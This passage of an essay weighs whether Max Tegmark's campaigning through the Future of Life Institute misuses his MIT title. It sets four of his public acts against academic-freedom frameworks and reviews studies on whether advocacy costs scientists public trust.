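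It is less clear who at MIT would settle a disputed case. The working group recommended that the faculty set up a body to advise on contested speech. In spring 2026, contributors to the MIT Faculty Newsletter (2026) were still asking for such a body, which they proposed as a standing committee on academic freedom.

### Four questions and four acts

Together these approaches suggest four questions about anything a professor does in public. Is the professor presenting a finding, a forecast or a demand? In what capacity are they acting? Whose money, staff or name are they using? Does the audience know enough about the professor's other roles and the basis for the claim? The first two questions come mostly from Weber and the AAUP, the third from MIT's rules on outside work, and the fourth from Pielke.

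The table applies them to four things Tegmark did.

| Act | Claim | Capacity | Resources | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-writing the 2025 oversight paper | Measured results and a model built on them | Researcher | Federal research funding | The authors named their funder |
| Signing the 2023 pause letter | A demand on companies and governments | Individual and FLI president | FLI's staff and website, with MIT's name as identification | His entry gave both roles, but FLI's PDF had no note that affiliations were only for identification |
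| Appearing on *Democracy Now!* in 2026 | A forecast and a case for regulation | Professor and campaigner | The programme's airtime | The headline gave only MIT, and the presenter called him FLI's co-founder |
| Signing the 2022 grant letter | A promise of money | FLI president | FLI's funds | He gave his FLI office but did not mention further checks |

The paper is the easiest case, because academic freedom exists to protect the publication of research. The only difficulty is disclosure. A funding statement shows who paid for the work but not what other positions the authors hold. Many journals ask authors to declare those too, and readers would want to know if an author leads a group that campaigns on the paper's subject. Declaring this would give reviewers a reason to check the assumptions with extra care, but it would not make the results less sound.

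The AAUP and MIT would judge the pause letter differently. MIT's present rules would allow its academics to sign as they did, but the AAUP asks professors to make "every effort" to show that they aren't speaking for their university, and FLI's PDF had no disclaimer. FLI bears more responsibility for that omission than most signatories. FLI, whose president was Tegmark, could have added a note to the whole document, which someone signing through the form on its website could not do.

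Weber would have had little objection to the television interview, because nobody had to watch and critics could reply elsewhere, even though no opponent was in the studio. MIT's working group imagined a similar case, in which a professor often goes on television to argue that universities should sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Its members criticised the dean in the story for dismissing the professor's complaint that colleagues shunned people with her views, but they did not criticise the professor for campaigning.

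The interview fares worse under Pielke's approach. Tegmark made no secret of wanting regulation, so he was not a stealth advocate in any obvious sense. But he cited his expertise as a scientist to support a forecast that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it. His own group's oversight paper doesn't establish that, because it tested only existing models in a few games. An accurate job title doesn't solve this problem, because it shows only that the speaker does research on AI. Tegmark could have said which part of the forecast came from experiments and which part was his own judgement.

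The grant letter differs from the other three because it was hardly speech about public affairs. Tegmark was using the powers of an office to promise an organisation's money. A recent dispute at the University of Michigan involved a similar distinction. The chair of its faculty senate, Derek Peterson, praised pro-Palestinian activists in a speech at the 2026 graduation ceremony. The AAUP, which argues that professors keep their rights when they speak at university events, defended him. Abrams and McGuire (2026), who are open critics of the AAUP, replied in *When the Guild Shows Its Hand* that he was carrying out a role the university had given him, so he was not speaking as a citizen.

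Whoever is right about Michigan, a promise of $100,000 is much less like a citizen's opinion than a graduation speech is. MIT could ask about the promise under its rules on outside work without threatening anyone's academic freedom. The letter's accuracy matters more here than the title "Prof.", because the letter described the grant as approved when, by FLI's account, some checks remained.

Some of these disagreements arise because the AAUP and MIT are deciding what a university may punish, while Weber and Pielke are describing what a good scholar should do. A professor can therefore have the right to say something but be wrong to say it in that way.

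### Whether advocacy costs scientists trust

Many scientists avoid campaigning because they fear losing credibility. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 29% of scientists engaged in advocacy and 58% were willing to. Nearly all the research on whether the fear is justified concerns climate scientists, and most of it is reassuring.

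In 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed a nationally representative sample of US adults Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist. The six versions ranged from a report of a recent finding, which is better seen as a baseline than as advocacy, to a call for a specific policy. According to PsyPost (2017), five of the six did no harm to the credibility of the scientist or his colleagues. The exception was a call for more nuclear power stations. A call for limits on carbon dioxide did no harm, so the problem seems to have been the controversy over nuclear power rather than advocating a specific policy.

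Surveys also suggest that people accept some involvement by scientists in policy. In a 2021 study that van Sebille and colleagues describe, 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans thought climate scientists should advocate for specific climate policies. They saw scientists who did so as less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy. Cologna, Mede and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025) and found that a majority in almost every country wanted scientists to take part in policymaking. This is weaker support for advocacy, since a scientist can take part by answering a minister's questions, which Pielke would call arbitration.

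Protesting doesn't seem to do much harm to scientists' credibility either. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, gave 2,856 Americans, matched to the population by age and gender, descriptions of an environmental scientist who endorsed or joined a protest. Neither the scientist nor environmental scientists in general lost credibility. The researchers had published their predictions and methods in advance, which makes it less likely that they selected a favorable result. Reynolds (2024), in *Does climate activism undermine scientific credibility?*, reported a similar finding among students. But the protests in the American experiment did not achieve the protesters' aim of reducing support for oil and gas drilling.

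Van Sebille and colleagues even found a small benefit from advocacy. They gave 996 Dutch adults one of two articles about replacing garden tiles with plants. One was neutral, and in the other a fictional professor added personal remarks and urged readers to "get rid of those garden tiles". Average credibility was above 5 out of 7 for both, and slightly higher for the professor who advocated. The published figures imply a gap of about 0.16 points, or less than a fifth of a standard deviation, which most people would not notice.

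This is a mild test of advocacy, since few people feel strongly about garden tiles. The professor in the second article also said he had removed his own, so readers may have liked that personal detail rather than the advocacy. There was also a small split within the average result. People who worried little about climate change tended to find the advocate less credible than the neutral author, while those who worried a lot found him more credible.

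Another result suggests that readers often fail to recognise advocacy. Fewer than 40% of those who read the second article agreed that the author's personal views had shaped it, although he had told them what to do. Readers who miss this are unlikely to guess that an "MIT professor" in a headline also chairs a campaign group.

The clearest evidence that advocacy can do harm comes from the journal *Nature*, which endorsed Joe Biden for US president in 2020. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, told randomly chosen participants about the endorsement and measured the effect. Trump supporters who heard about it trusted *Nature* much less, requested far fewer of its articles on vaccines and lost some trust in scientists in general. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and the study found little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's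 opinion of either candidate.

This is a good argument against MIT endorsing campaigns such as FLI's, and for distinguishing carefully between endorsement and affiliation. It applies less to Tegmark, who speaks for himself and for FLI and was not backing a candidate.

It is also uncertain whether disclosure helps. Van Sebille and colleagues cite earlier work in which scientists lost trust by adopting a persuasive tone when people expected information, but not when they were open about their motives. *Values in environmental research* (2017) reports two experiments in which scientists who acknowledged their values could lose credibility. The effect varied with whether the audience shared those values and whether the scientist's conclusion went against them. A professor who mentions a campaign role may therefore lose credibility. That is not a good reason to keep quiet about the role, because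 an audience that trusts a speaker less after learning a relevant fact may be judging the speaker more accurately.

None of these studies involved a professor who leads a campaign about AI. A ban on superintelligence is a specific policy, like building nuclear power stations, but it may be less divisive, since most people in FLI's own poll supported waiting. The experiments also mostly measured reactions to a single message from a stranger, while Tegmark has campaigned publicly for more than ten years.

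These studies also mostly measured the public's trust. *Advocacy*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes public trust from a scientist's standing among colleagues, who may start to doubt whether a campaigner can still produce objective work. Colleagues can judge methods in a way the public can't, so their doubts matter more for the research itself. An experiment in which AI researchers review the same paper with and without a campaigner's name on it would be more useful here than another survey of the public.

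### The case for professors who campaign

Defenders of dual roles often argue that researchers have a duty to warn. An engineer who finds that a bridge may collapse should alert the city council as well as publish the finding. On this view, a researcher who believes that AI could escape human control has a similar obligation, and stating an MIT affiliation helps people decide whether to take the warning seriously.

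The comparison with an engineer who warns about an unsafe bridge is persuasive about the duty to warn, but less so about the remedy. The engineer knows whether the bridge is safe but has no special knowledge of whether the city should repair it, close it or run a ferry. Similarly, computer science is a small part of what anyone would need to know to choose between a six-month pause, a licensing system and an international ban. The duty to warn also depends on how good the evidence is. Engineers can calculate the load on a bridge, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance of losing control of superintelligence. Researchers still have a duty to warn, since waiting for certainty could mean waiting too long, but they must be frank about the uncertainty.

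The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 is a respectable precedent for advocacy by scientists. In it, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. They went well beyond physics, and few people now think they should have kept silent. But governments had already tested hydrogen bombs, so the signatories did not have to persuade anyone that the technology was possible. They also issued a single appeal, whereas FLI is a permanent organisation with a large budget.

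The Union of Concerned Scientists is a closer match, because academics set it up at MIT as a lasting campaign group. MIT's working group mentioned it as an example of speech a university should protect.

Precedents can mislead, though, because people remember the warnings they admire. Shockley also used his scientific reputation to campaign on what he considered an urgent threat to humanity, and geneticists had good reason to reject his claims. A Nobel Prize or a professorship looked the same to the public in either case, but the admired warnings had better evidence behind them.

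Tegmark's defenders also appeal to academic freedom. The argument is decisive against anyone who wants MIT to silence him, but it has no force against critics who merely disagree with him, because they are using the same freedom. MIT's working group wrote that the university has no obligation to protect its members from the political consequences of their own speech.

### The case against

The most common complaint is that the campaign borrows MIT's authority. MIT appoints professors for their research and teaching and does not check their views on legislation. If people give those views extra weight because they come from an "MIT professor," the campaign gains credibility it did not earn. Tegmark's current research makes the title relevant to questions about how AI systems work and whether people can supervise them, but it does not make him an authority on public opinion or relations with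 China.

People who speak for AI companies also gain authority from their technical success and often from their academic careers. If professors who advocate for a cause couldn't use their titles in public, the debate would lose independent critics but keep the companies' well-paid advocates. It would be fairer to expect everyone to disclose the role that gives them a stake in the outcome.

Incentives are a subtler problem. Campaigns need clear and urgent messages, but research often produces mixed results, so someone who does both has to choose which findings to promote. Tegmark turned the oversight paper's "Compton constant" into a public demand on companies. The paper's more reassuring findings would have been less useful for a campaign.

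All scientists select what to publicise, and so do university press offices. The usual protection against this selectivity is that the paper remains public, so anyone can quote the parts a campaigner left out. This works well when opponents have the skill and time to read the paper but badly for a television audience, so the claims professors make in interviews need more scrutiny than the ones in their papers.

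Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues criticize the wider research community in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that AI safety grew out of overlapping groups interested in effective altruism and existential risk. These groups, they write, use web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions both to build their community and to produce its knowledge. This makes moral conviction hard to separate from factual claims. If the people who fund, conduct and judge the research already share a belief, their agreement is weaker evidence for that belief than it appears.

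Parts of FLI's record fit this description. Its fellowships are only for research aimed at existential risk, and two of the seven reviewers for its 2026 AI Safety Index led groups that FLI grants were meant to benefit. But people in the field disagree widely, with estimates of the danger ranging from negligible to very likely, and even FLI's largest donor has publicly criticised its methods. A close community can also be right. Climate scientists review one another's papers too, and their conclusions are strong because the measurements came from many independent groups.

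Tegmark's job at MIT could make this problem better or worse. University researchers work with colleagues who don't share their assumptions, and with students whose work needs to impress examiners and employers outside AI safety. A researcher who worked only for FLI would meet fewer such people. But an MIT affiliation can also make an idea from a small community look widely accepted among scientists. Which effect is larger depends on how often people outside that community test the work, and on whether Tegmark and FLI report unfavorable results.
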